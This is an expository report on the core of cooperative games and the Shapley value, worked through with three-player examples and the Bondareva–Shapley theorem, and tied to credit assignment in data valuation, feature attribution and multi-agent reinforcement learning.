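# The core of a cooperative game as a rule for sharing reward and assigning credit

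## Shared rewards and the credit assignment problem

When three people earn 100 together, someone has to decide how much each receives. They could split it equally or pay each person for their contribution, but contributions are hard to separate when nobody could have earned anything alone. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics and economics that studies groups able to make binding agreements, has several rules for dividing a joint reward. One is the core, the set of divisions under which no group could do better by leaving and working on its own. The best-known alternative is the Shapley value, which gives each person an average of what they add by joining the others.

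Researchers in machine learning face the same problem. A model's accuracy may depend on thousands of data points, and a team of robots may receive a single score for a whole match. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much of the result each contributor deserves. Tran, Ta and colleagues (2024) treat credit assignment as another name for reward allocation in *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games*.

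### Games as lists of values

A player is one contributor to a shared reward, such as a person, a firm, a data point, an input feature, a creator or a learning agent (a program that adjusts its behaviour in response to reward). A coalition is any group $S$ of players, and the grand coalition $N$ contains all $n$ of them. The coalition value $v(S)$ is the reward that $S$ would obtain without the other players, and the empty coalition has value 0.

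These values, one for each group, make up the whole game. Effort, need and seniority matter only if they change what some group could earn. Three players form seven non-empty groups, but twenty form more than a million, so the full list of values is too long to write out for large games.

An allocation is a list $x$ of shares, one per player, that sums to $v(N)$. The total share of a group $S$ is $x(S)$. For example, if the three people split their 100 equally, any two of them have a total share of about 67.

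The examples throughout this report are two three-player games. In both, a single player earns nothing and all three together earn 100, so the games differ only in what each pair can earn.

| Group | Value in Game A | Value in Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Any single player | 0 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 50 | 90 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 40 | 80 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 10 | 60 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

In Game A no pair earns more than half of the full reward, so the last person to join makes a large difference. In Game B a pair can already earn most of the reward. Because of this difference, Game A has divisions in the core, meaning that no group can do better by leaving, while the core of Game B is empty.

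### What a player adds

A player's marginal contribution to a group is the increase in the group's value when that player joins, so it can differ from group to group. In Game A, player 2 adds nothing when working alone, 10 when joining player 3, 50 when joining player 1, and 60 when joining both. A rule for sharing the reward has to use one of these four values as player 2's contribution or combine them.

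The simplest choice is leave-one-out credit, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, which measures how much the total reward would fall if player $i$ were absent. In Game A it gives 90, 60 and 50, which sum to 200, twice the reward available. In Game B it gives 40, 20 and 10, which leaves 30 unassigned. Leave-one-out credit is therefore not an allocation in general, although it has other uses.

Lloyd Shapley introduced a value that always adds up in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an evaluation, made in advance, of a player's prospects in the game. To compute it, imagine that the players arrive one at a time, and pay each of them the marginal contribution to the group already present. Then average those payments over every possible order of arrival. Take the order 2, 3, 1 in Game A. Player 2 arrives first and adds 0, player 3 raises the value from 0 to 10, and player 1 raises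 it from 10 to 100 and so adds 90. All six orders look like this:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 30 | 25 |

The payments in each row sum to 100, because the value climbs from 0 to 100 whatever route it takes, and so the averages sum to 100 as well. The Shapley value of Game A is (45, 30, 25). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives the same average as a formula:

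$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every group $S$ that contains player $i$, $|S|$ is the number of players in the group, and $S\setminus\{i\}$ is the group without $i$. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which $i$ arrives immediately after the other members of $S$. For player 1 in Game A, the weights are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving second after either of the other players, and 1/3 for arriving last, which gives 0 + 50/6 + 40/6 + 90/3 = 45.

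*If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) lists the four properties on which most arguments for the Shapley value rest. The shares sum to $v(N)$; interchangeable players receive the same share; a player who never adds anything receives nothing; and if two games are added together, each player's shares add too. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties, but none of them concerns whether a group would do better on its own. In Game B the Shapley value is roughly (41.7, 31.7, 26.7), so players 1 and 2 together receive about 73 when they could earn 90 as a pair.

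### Credit assignment in learning systems

The artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem, under that name, in 1961. When a program learns to play chess or checkers, its only feedback is whether it won. A win may result from a million internal decisions, and the program needs some way to divide the credit among them. Minsky considered giving each decision one-millionth of the credit. He argued that this works when the decisions are nearly independent, but that machines with such independent decisions are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

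Minsky's cautionary example was Friedberg's system, which tried to write computer programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success made the instructions involved more likely to appear again in the same positions. The system learned a few extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed the failure to credit assignment. A single instruction achieves nothing alone, so credit for a working program can only go to groups of instructions that perform some function together. In terms of the games above, single players earn 0 and only coalitions have value.

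The equal split that Minsky doubted is still in use. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models, which trains them by rewarding good outcomes. Language models write in small units of text called tokens, and some common training methods give every token in an answer the same credit. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs. It becomes less informative as outputs grow. The model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from one hard mathematics competition, and an agent that browses the web or repairs software can use several hundred thousand. If such an agent makes one wrong early move and fails, dozens of correct later moves receive the same penalty. Zhang counted 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that try to assign credit more finely, only four of which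 deal with several agents at once.

### Credit over time and credit among parts

Minsky's chess program raises two questions that researchers now usually separate: which past action mattered (temporal credit assignment) and which component mattered (structural credit assignment). Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, illustrate the temporal problem with a checkers player who wins without knowing which moves helped and which did harm. They illustrate the structural problem with robot soccer, where a learning algorithm has to judge one player's role in the team's victory. The use of "structural" varies a little. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, applies it to the internal decisions of a single learner, while *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it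 for the parameters of a neural network and treats credit to agents as a separate problem.

The core addresses credit among parts. A coalition's value is what the group would obtain, with no record of who acted when. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) includes a dictionary of matching ideas from game theory and reinforcement learning. It accordingly pairs the Shapley value with credit among several agents, and the core with the stability of a credit scheme.

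However, whether a problem involves assigning credit over time or among parts depends partly on how it is described. Agogino and Tumer showed how to turn the first kind of problem into the second, so that a move in a sequence can be a player in a game. They assign a separate small decision maker to every situation a single learner can meet. The decision makers all choose their moves in advance, and the learner follows those choices. To measure what one decision maker contributed, they replace its move with a null move, after which the run earns no more reward.

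*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a review of multi-agent reinforcement learning, gives an example of why a team needs individual credit. Two agents gather resources on a grid, and both receive a reward of 1 whenever either agent collects a resource. Agent A sees a resource and moves away from it just as agent B collects another. Both agents receive 1, so training strengthens A's tendency to move away from resources.

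Leave-one-out credit would fix this. Without A the team would still have earned 1, so A's credit is 0. If A had collected its own resource as well, its credit would have been 1. Agogino and Tumer call this quantity the difference utility. An agent that raises its own difference utility cannot lower the team's reward, because the subtracted part does not depend on the agent's actions. The full team reward has this property too, but in a large team the other agents' effects on the total make it hard for each agent to detect its own. The subtraction removes much of this noise. Leave-one-out credits do not generally add up to the team's reward, but this is not a problem in training, where the credit only has to point each agent in a useful direction. It would be a problem for payments to people, which have to come out of a fixed sum.

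Some early learning systems assigned credit through payments between their parts instead of a central calculation. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe John Holland's bucket brigade in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Simple rules bid for the right to act, and the winners pay their bids to the rules that were active one step earlier. A rule that never receives the final reward can therefore still earn by helping to set up a rule that does. In Eric Baum's Hayek system, the right to act is property that its current owner sells to the highest bidder. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, reported that Hayek learned to solve arbitrary block-stacking problems when given intermediate rewards and simple features. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version, which typically stalled at stacks of five blocks. *Decentralized Reinforcement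 Learning* (2020) notes that nobody had proved that such bidding schemes optimise the whole system's objective.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) returned to this idea with language models, running auctions among agents that each had a narrow role and could write only short outputs. The agents' score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 15.9% to 43.9% on average and 57.0% in the best run. The same underlying model scored 51.9% without those limits. Such payments pass credit from each step to the one before it, without any check on whether a group receives as much as it could earn by itself.

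### Four learning settings as games

Applying cooperative game theory to a learning system requires choosing the players and deciding what $v(S)$ measures. Four settings come up repeatedly.

| Setting | Players | What $v(S)$ measures | What a share is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data points, or the people and firms that supply them | Performance of a model trained only on the data in $S$ | Paying suppliers; telling useful data from useless |
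| Input features | The separate pieces of information a model reads about each case | Accuracy of the model when it has only the features in $S$ | Explaining which inputs the model relies on |
| Creators' content | Writers, musicians, artists or publishers | Revenue a service would earn with only the works of $S$ | Setting royalties or licence fees |
| Agents in a team | Learning agents that receive a common reward | Reward the team would earn with only the agents in $S$ taking part | Giving each agent its own training signal |

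The consequences of a low share differ across the rows of the table. A data supplier or musician who receives too little can withdraw, alone or with others, and the core was designed with that threat in mind. Input features and agents under one owner's control cannot withdraw, so for them a stable division is at most a standard of fairness towards groups, and it needs a justification other than preventing departures.

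Learning systems have one practical advantage over firms. As Yan and Procaccia point out, nobody can know which tasks a subset of a company's employees would have completed on their own, but an analyst can run a model on a subset of its features and measure the accuracy. The analyst still has to choose a baseline. A model with no information can guess, so the empty group scores 0 only if the analyst subtracts the score from guessing.

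It is also unclear what an agent's absence should mean in the middle of a task. The agent might stand still, act at random or hand over to an older version of itself. Zhang makes the corresponding point about credit for a single step in a language model's output. Measuring that credit requires comparing what the model did with some replacement, and the quantity measured depends on which replacement is chosen, what happens afterwards and how the result is scored. Two analysts who remove an agent in different ways can calculate different coalition values for the same team, and therefore different shares, even if they use the same rule for dividing the reward.

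## The core: divisions no group can better by leaving

An allocation is in the core if every group receives at least as much as it could earn without the others. It has to meet two conditions:

$$x(N)=v(N),\qquad x(S)\ge v(S)\ \text{ for every group } S$$

The equation holds for any allocation, and the inequalities cover every group, including single players. *The Solutions of a Symmetric Market Game* (Shapley, 1958) described the core as the allocations in which all coalitions are "satisfied".

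Under the allocation (95, 5, 0) in Game A, players 2 and 3 receive 5 between them but could earn 10 as a pair, so their deficit is 5. If they left and split the extra 5 equally, they would get 7.5 and 2.5, and both would gain. Any group with a positive deficit can do the same. A group without one cannot, because no split of $v(S)$ would raise every member's share. The inequalities therefore hold exactly when no group can do better by leaving.

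*Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition* (Shapley and Shubik, 1963) defines the core differently, as the set of allocations that no other allocation dominates. One allocation dominates another if every member of some group prefers it and the group could earn its members' combined shares under that allocation by itself. The two definitions agree whenever separate groups never lose by merging, as in Games A and B.

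### The core of Game A

In Game A the shares sum to 100, so saying that players 1 and 2 must receive at least 50 is the same as saying that player 3 can receive at most 50. Rewriting the conditions for the other two pairs in the same way gives the whole core:

$$0\le x_1\le 90,\qquad 0\le x_2\le 60,\qquad 0\le x_3\le 50,\qquad x_1+x_2+x_3=100$$

With three players, every allocation without negative shares is a point in a triangle. Each corner gives the whole reward to one player, the opposite side gives that player nothing, and the centre is the equal split. The limits of 90, 60 and 50 on players 1, 2 and 3 each cut a triangle off that player's corner, with sides one tenth, four tenths and five tenths as long as those of the full triangle. The cuts do not overlap, so a six-sided region remains, covering 58% of the area. Its corners are (90, 10, 0), (90, 0, 10), (50, 0, 50), (0, 50, 50), (0,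 60, 40) and (40, 60, 0). They match the six rows of the order-of-arrival table above, which does not happen in every game. The equal split and the Shapley value both lie inside the region.

Shapley and Shubik compared four games in which three players together earn 3 and every pair earns the same amount, which varies from game to game. If pairs earn nothing, the core is the whole triangle of possible divisions. If they earn 1, the core is a large hexagon, and if they earn 2, it contains only the equal split. If they earn 3, the core is empty. Shapley and Shubik suggested a rule of thumb, which they admitted was vague, that the range of outcomes narrows as middle-sized groups gain power.

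### A ceiling on every share

The upper limits in Game A are the players' leave-one-out credits. This holds in every game. The players other than $i$ form a group, and in a stable allocation that group receives at least its value, so

$$x_i = v(N)-x(N\setminus\{i\})\le v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

No stable share can exceed what the player adds to everyone else. The same argument limits groups: $x(S)$ can be at most $v(N)-v(N\setminus S)$.

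If the others would earn just as much without a player, that player must therefore receive nothing, however much they would add to a smaller group. Game B also has no stable allocation under this ceiling, because its leave-one-out credits sum to only 70 and the players have 100 to distribute. Larger games can pass this test and still have an empty core, so a full answer needs the condition in the next section.

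### From Edgeworth to Princeton

The economist Francis Edgeworth described the idea in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), a book about people who make contracts and can drop them for better ones. One of his examples is a co-operative whose labourers, capitalists and manager agree on how to distribute what they produce together. Edgeworth called a contract a settlement if no change to it would have the consent of all its parties. A settlement was final if, in addition, nobody could upset it by recontracting, which meant making a new deal with some people without the consent of others. Economists now call the set of final settlements the core.

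Edgeworth began with Robinson Crusoe paying Friday wages for labour. Many bargains are possible, from terms that leave Friday no better off than working alone to terms that leave Crusoe with no gain. Edgeworth considered deadlock the characteristic evil of such cases. He then added a second, identical trader on each side. Suppose the contracts strongly favour the two sellers. One seller can strike a deal with both buyers that is better for all three, leaving the other seller with no customers. That seller has to return with a better offer, so the most lopsided contracts cannot last. As more traders join, the range of possible contracts keeps shrinking, and in the limit only the competitive price remains.

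Game theorists returned to the idea at Princeton in the early 1950s. In *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, Shubik (2017) recalls a group in the mathematics department that included Shapley, Donald Gillies, John Nash and Marvin Minsky, who later wrote about credit assignment. Shapley and Gillies were trying to find out whether every game has a stable set, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced. A stable set is a collection of allocations that do not dominate one another but together dominate all the rest. A game can have many stable sets, and each of them contains the core. Gillies studied their intersection in his 1953 thesis. Shubik, who had read some economics, pointed out that Edgeworth had already described the undominated allocations. For two traders the core and the stable set are identical, and the group saw the difference only when they looked at two traders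 on each side.

Credit for the modern definition is disputed. Aumann (1961) credits Gillies in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*. Zhao (2018) argues in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley* that Shapley was the first to define the core as a solution, in 1955. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, finds the definition in both a 1952 note by Shapley and Gillies's thesis, and the American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007* reports that both men commonly receive credit. In his memoir, Shubik writes that he believes Shapley chose the name. He had also thought that Shapley first proposed the core as a solution in its own right, but Shapley told him that the idea had come up in their conversations. Shubik places the moment when they understood it somewhere between 1952 and 1959,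 which suggests that no exact date exists.

### What the definition takes for granted

A group can use its value as a threat only if its members can make a binding agreement to cooperate and divide the proceeds. Without one, the group may be underpaid and still have no safe way to leave. In "so long, sucker", a game invented by Shubik and his friends, players can't make binding agreements. They need coalitions to win, but they also have to betray a partner at some point. Nash once betrayed John McCarthy, who angrily used his few remaining moves to punish Nash.

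People can reach binding agreements without a central planner. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes a bargaining procedure by Perry and Reny in which anyone may, at any moment, propose a group and a division of its earnings. If everyone named accepts, the group leaves and the others continue bargaining. Perry and Reny showed that a class of self-enforcing outcomes of this procedure coincides with the core when the game and all the smaller games inside it have stable allocations.

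The definition also assumes that every group can form, which is a strong assumption in a large game. If a group cannot form, its inequality no longer applies, so the core grows or stays the same. In Game A, if players 2 and 3 cannot form a group on their own, player 1's share is no longer capped at 90, and even (100, 0, 0) is stable.

Another premise is that a group can split its earnings however it likes. This requires something like money, which one player can hand to another without loss. Shubik recalls that economists in the 1950s mocked this as a "utility pill" and thought it made cooperative game theory nearly useless. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had adopted it because it greatly simplified calculation. But the core does not depend on it. Aumann defined a version without such payments, and Edgeworth's traders, who exchange goods, never needed them. In Aumann's version, each group has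 a list of outcomes its members can reach, and the group upsets an allocation only if one of those outcomes is better for every member. Suppose that the 10 earned by players 2 and 3 in Game A is a prize that only player 2 can hold. Player 3 then gains nothing by leaving with player 2, so the allocation (95, 5, 0) survives.

The premise that fails most often is that $v(S)$ does not depend on what outsiders do. It is reasonable for traders who own their goods and can swap them among themselves, but wrong for firms selling in the same market, where the price depends on how much all of them produce. Two firms that leave a cartel of three cannot work out their profit without knowing how much the third will produce.

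Analysts handle this by adopting a convention about what outsiders do. In a variant of Game A, player 3, when left out, can sit idle, obstruct the other two or help them. Players 1 and 2 would earn 50 if player 3 sits idle, 20 if player 3 obstructs them and 70 if player 3 helps. Obstructing and helping both take some effort from player 3.

| Convention | Player 3's assumed behaviour | Value of players 1 and 2 | Ceiling on player 3's share |
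|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Obstructs | 20 | 80 |
| Fixed default | Sits idle | 50 | 50 |
| Self-interested | Sits idle, to save effort | 50 | 50 |
| Optimistic | Helps | 70 | 30 |

The pessimistic convention counts only what a group can guarantee itself. It has two versions, depending on whether the group must commit to a plan before the outsiders act or can respond to what they do. If both sides can randomise and the group cares only about its total, von Neumann's minimax theorem makes the two versions equal. This convention may assume that outsiders would harm a group at their own expense, which makes leaving look worse than it is. The self-interested convention avoids this, but with several outsiders it also needs an assumption about whether they stay together or split up. Some models use a separate value for each possible arrangement of the outsiders.

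Pessimistic values are the lowest and so produce the largest core, while optimistic values produce the smallest. An allocation that is stable under the optimistic convention is stable under all the others, so checking that case first may make it unnecessary to check the rest. An analyst who assumes that an absent learning agent stands still is using a fixed default, and the resulting shares depend on it just as player 3's do here.

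### The glove game

One person owns a left glove and two people each own a right glove. A pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. If either right-glove owner leaves, the other two people can still make a pair, so each right-glove owner has a leave-one-out credit of 0 and can't receive anything in a stable allocation. The only stable allocation is (1, 0, 0), which gives everything to the owner of the left glove.

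The Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The left-glove owner completes a pair unless they arrive first, which happens in a third of the orders, and each right-glove owner completes one in one of the six orders. This division looks better for the right-glove owners, but it gives the left-glove owner and either of them only 5/6 together when they could earn 1. The left-glove owner can offer one of them 1/4 and keep 3/4. The other would then accept 1/8 rather than get nothing, and the bidding continues downwards.

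Shapley analysed the game for any number of gloves. With equal numbers of left and right gloves, the core contains every allocation in which the owners receive $p$ for each left glove and $1-p$ for each right glove, where $p$ is a single price between 0 and 1. With unequal numbers, the owners of the scarcer kind receive everything. In a market with a thousand gloves of each kind, any such price is stable, but adding one right glove reduces the price of all right gloves to zero. Real bargaining is probably not so sensitive to a single glove.

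The two right-glove owners could also agree to sell only as a team. The left-glove owner would then face a single seller, and any split would be possible. The core doesn't reflect this agreement, because it depends only on what a group could earn by leaving, and two right gloves earn nothing. Shapley's stable sets do include such splits. In this game, each stable set is a curve from (1, 0, 0) to an allocation in which the right-glove owners share the whole reward. He interpreted such curves as descriptions of established forms of collusion, such as rebates and boycotts.

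It is also unclear how bargaining would reach (1, 0, 0). The left-glove owner needs a partner, and no right-glove owner gains by accepting zero. In Shapley's terms, this allocation dominates no other. Bargaining can keep lowering the right-glove owner's share, which brings the division closer to the core, but nobody has a reason to take the last step.

In other games the problem is that too many divisions are stable. In Game A player 1 can receive anything from 0 to 90. The allocation (0, 50, 50) is in the core even though the total would fall by 90 without player 1. Player 1 would gain nothing by quitting alone and has no partner to leave with, because player 2 already receives 50, all that the two of them could earn together, and player 3 receives more than a pair with player 1 would earn. The core inequalities reflect only threats that would benefit the players who carry them out.

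The usual reply is that the core is about stability rather than fairness. Serrano presents it as a prediction of which divisions can last when groups are free to form, and the Shapley value as a recommendation about who deserves what. On this reading, the harsh result in the glove game reflects the bargaining power of the player who owns the only left glove, and the Shapley division of 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 would not last even if it seems fairer. According to Shubik, von Neumann did not mind having many answers. He thought it premature to single out one point, and was unenthusiastic about Shapley's value for that reason.

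The reply is convincing where people can leave. There the core limits the possible divisions, and something else has to choose among them. Edgeworth had already remarked that the choice among possible settlements is arbitrary without arbitration. In Game A, an arbitrator could choose the equal split, the Shapley value or a division based on need, and no group would gain by leaving. But in the glove game, an arbitrator could give the right-glove owners a share only by preventing the left-glove owner from making a separate deal.

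## The condition for a stable division to exist

In the majority game, three players compete for a prize of 1, and any two of them can take all of it. Suppose players 1 and 2 agree to split it equally. Player 3, who would get nothing, can offer player 2 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4, and both gain. Player 1 can then win player 3 over with an offer of 0.5. That leaves two players with half each and one with nothing, as in the first agreement, so the bidding can go on forever.

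However the three players divide the prize of 1, at least one of them has a positive share. The other two then have less than 1 between them and could take the whole prize together, so no division is stable and the core is empty.

The same values can arise without a vote. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın, 2026) describes three players who want an indivisible item that none can afford alone. Any two can buy it by pooling their budgets, and the third budget adds nothing.

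Adding up the conditions for the pairs gives a quicker proof. Each pair must receive at least 1, so the three pair totals must add up to at least 3. But every player belongs to two pairs, so the totals count each share twice and add up to only 2. Game B fails in the same way. Its pairs must receive at least 90, 80 and 60, a total of 230, but counting each share twice gives only 200. In Game A the pair values add up to 100, well within the limit.

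### Players who split their time

Counting every share twice is one way to combine the core inequalities. To cover the others, give each group $S$ a weight $\lambda_S\ge 0$. The weights are balanced if, for every player, the weights of the groups containing that player add up to 1:

$$\sum_{S\ni i}\lambda_S=1\quad\text{for every player } i$$

The weights describe a timetable in which each player divides one unit of time among groups, and $\lambda_S$ is the fraction that every member of $S$ spends working in $S$. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, assume that a group earns $v(S)$ if its members take part fully, and a proportional part of $v(S)$ if each gives it only a fraction of their time. In Game B, each player could spend half their time with each of the other two. The pairs would then earn 45, 40 and 30, a total of 115, while all three players working together full time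 earn 100. In Game A, the pairs would earn a total of only 50 on the same timetable.

If every weight is 0 or 1, the timetable splits the players into separate full-time groups. In a less obvious timetable for four players, player 1 spends a third of the time with each of the others, who spend their remaining two thirds working as a trio. The weights are 1/3 on each of player 1's pairs and 2/3 on the trio.

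A game is balanced if no timetable earns more than the grand coalition:

$$\sum_{S}\lambda_S\,v(S)\le v(N)\quad\text{for all balanced weights}$$

The timetable is only a way to compare what the groups could earn with what there is to share, so the players don't need to be able to work part time.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

A game has a non-empty core if and only if it is balanced. Olga Bondareva published this result in the early 1960s, and Shapley reached it independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). According to *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025), Bondareva used linear programming duality, while Shapley gave a short proof using convex cones.

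A linear program is a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear conditions. To prove the theorem with one, set aside the fixed reward and ask how little money would be enough to satisfy every group:

$$\text{minimise } x(N)\quad\text{subject to } x(S)\ge v(S)\ \text{ for every non-empty group } S$$

The grand coalition is one of these groups, so the minimum is at least $v(N)$. If it equals $v(N)$, the shares that achieve it add up to the available reward and satisfy every group, so they lie in the core. Conversely, any allocation in the core satisfies every group with shares that add up to $v(N)$, so the minimum can be no higher. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when the minimum is $v(N)$.

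Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each condition of the first. Here the variables are the weights, and the dual looks for the timetable that earns the most:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_S \lambda_S\,v(S)\quad\text{subject to } \sum_{S\ni i}\lambda_S=1\ \text{ for every player } i,\quad \lambda_S\ge 0$$

Take any shares $x$ that meet the conditions of the first program and any weights that meet those of the second. Then

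$$\sum_S\lambda_S\,v(S)\;\le\;\sum_S\lambda_S\,x(S)\;=\;\sum_i x_i\sum_{S\ni i}\lambda_S\;=\;x(N)$$

The inequality holds because each group receives at least its value and no weight is negative. The next step collects each player's terms, and the last uses the fact that each player's weights add up to 1. So no timetable can earn more than the total paid out by a division that gives every group at least its value. If $x$ is in the core, that total is $v(N)$, so the game is balanced, which proves one direction of the theorem.

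The other direction uses the strong duality theorem of linear programming. If a program has an optimal solution, so does its dual, and the two optimal values are equal. The first program has an optimal solution because paying every player the largest value of any group (counting the empty group's 0) meets its conditions, and its total can't fall below $v(N)$. If the game is balanced, no timetable earns more than $v(N)$. Putting weight 1 on the grand coalition earns exactly that, so the maximum of the dual is $v(N)$. By strong duality, the minimum of the first program is also $v(N)$, so the core is not empty.

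In Game B both programs have the value 115. The shares (55, 35, 25) give each pair exactly what it could earn on its own, and they add up to the 115 that the half-time timetable brings in. The reward is therefore 15 too small for a stable division to exist. If the players could divide their time, they would earn 115 and could share it in this way. Bludov and Musin call the set of such outcomes the fractional core, which is never empty in an ordinary cooperative game.

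*On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) derives this theorem from a result in finance, the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which links the absence of riskless profits in a market to the existence of a consistent way to price everything traded there. The shares in a game correspond to the prices in a market, and a timetable that earns more than $v(N)$ corresponds to a riskless profit.

### Which timetables to check

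There are infinitely many timetables, but only a finite number matter. A collection of groups is balanced if some timetable uses all of its groups and no others. It is minimal if it contains no smaller balanced collection. For three players there are five minimal balanced collections besides the grand coalition itself:

| Groups in the timetable | Weight on each | Earnings in Game A | Earnings in Game B |
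|---|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 alone; players 2 and 3 | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Player 2 alone; players 1 and 3 | 1 | 40 | 80 |
| Player 3 alone; players 1 and 2 | 1 | 50 | 90 |
| The three pairs | 1/2 | 50 | 115 |

No earnings in Game A exceed 100, so the game is balanced and has a stable division. Game B fails this condition only in the last row.

*Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) gives a short proof that a minimal collection has only one possible set of weights. If it had two, we could move from one set along the line through both until some weight reached zero. The groups that still had positive weights would form a smaller balanced collection, which contradicts minimality. A minimal collection therefore has at most $n$ groups, because $n$ equations cannot determine more than $n$ unknown weights. Every other timetable is an average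 of minimal ones, so it can't earn more than the best of them.

Shapley and Shubik note that if separate groups never lose by merging, only the minimal collections in which every two groups overlap need checking. For three players, that leaves the three pairs, so a stable division exists exactly when the pair values add up to at most twice $v(N)$.

The groups that leave out one person, each with weight $1/(n-1)$, also form a balanced collection. Checking it is equivalent to the earlier test of whether the leave-one-out credits cover the reward, which a larger game can pass even though its core is empty. Suppose four players share a reward of 100. Player 1 earns 60 with any one or two of the others, the other three earn 90 as a trio, and all smaller groups earn nothing. The leave-one-out credits are 10, 40, 40 and 40, which add up to 130, so the game passes. But the four-player timetable described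 above earns 20 from each of player 1's pairs and 60 from the trio. The total of 120 exceeds the reward, so the core is empty. In a stable division, player 1 would receive at most 10, so each of the others would need at least 50 for their pair with player 1 to receive 60, and those three shares alone would add up to at least 150.

The number of minimal collections grows extremely fast. Bludov and Zuev proved that for large $n$ it is approximately $2^{n^2-n+1}/n!$, which is about $2\times10^{96}$ for twenty players. Twenty players form only about a million groups, so solving the first linear program is far easier than checking every collection. For small games the collections can still be useful, because they depend only on the number of players, not on the coalition values. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability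 and other topics*, generated all of them for up to seven players and reported that such a list let them check several properties of games faster than with linear programming.

For large games, the theorem is useful in practice mainly because it gives short proofs that the core is empty. To prove that a twenty-player game has no stable division, it is enough to list at most twenty groups with their weights and values.

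### When a player leaves

A game with a stable division can contain smaller games without one. Shapley and Shubik give an example with four players. Any two of players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, while player 4 earns nothing alone or with one partner. Any three players earn 1, and all four earn 2. If each receives 1/2, every group is satisfied. But if player 4 leaves, the other three are left with the majority game, which has no stable division. The four-player division was stable only because player 4 added enough reward to satisfy every pair.

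Shapley and Shubik call a game totally balanced if it has a non-empty core and the game played by each subgroup of its players does too. Game A is totally balanced, because a game between two players has a stable division whenever they lose nothing by working together. Perry and Reny's bargaining result, described earlier, assumes this property. Shapley and Shubik proved that the totally balanced games are exactly those that arise from a certain kind of market, which the next section describes.

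### All-or-nothing games

In some games each group either wins or loses, as in a vote or a project that needs a minimum set of skills. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) calls a game simple if every group's value is 0 or 1 and adding players never turns a winning group into a losing one. If the grand coalition wins, the core of a simple game is non-empty exactly when some player has a veto, meaning that no group can win without that player.

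If a player has a veto, giving that player the whole prize is stable, because every winning group includes them. If nobody has a veto, then for each player there is a winning group without them, so all the other players together also win, and the player's leave-one-out credit is 0. No stable share can exceed this credit, but the shares must add up to 1, so no stable division exists. The same argument shows that players without a veto receive nothing in any stable division, so the core consists of all the ways to divide the prize among the players who have one. The glove game has this form, with the left-glove owner holding the veto.

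In a weighted majority game, each player has a number of votes and a group wins if it has more than half of them. A stable division exists exactly when the other players cannot win without the player who has the most votes. Having two distinct minimal majorities does not always make the core empty, although Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) remark in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* that it does. For example, if the players have 2, 1 and 1 votes, player 1 can form a minimal majority with either of the others, but player 1 has a veto, so the core contains (1, 0, 0).

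They also proved that computing the Shapley value of a weighted majority game is as hard as counting the solutions of some of the hardest known search problems. The core is much easier to compute for these games, but it is often empty.

### Rewards that players cannot transfer

The theorem assumes that groups can divide their earnings freely, so it does not cover Aumann's version of the core, in which each group has a list of outcomes instead of a single value.

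Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Complexity of constructing solutions in the core based on synergies among coalitions*, give a small game of this kind without a stable outcome. If players 1 and 2 work together, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If players 2 and 3 work together, player 2 gets 2 and player 3 gets 1. If players 3 and 1 work together, player 3 gets 2 and player 1 gets 1. Anyone left alone gets nothing, and the three together can do no better than one pair and one person alone. If players 1 and 2 form a pair, player 2 can do better by moving to player 3, who also gains. The other two pairs are unstable for the same reason.

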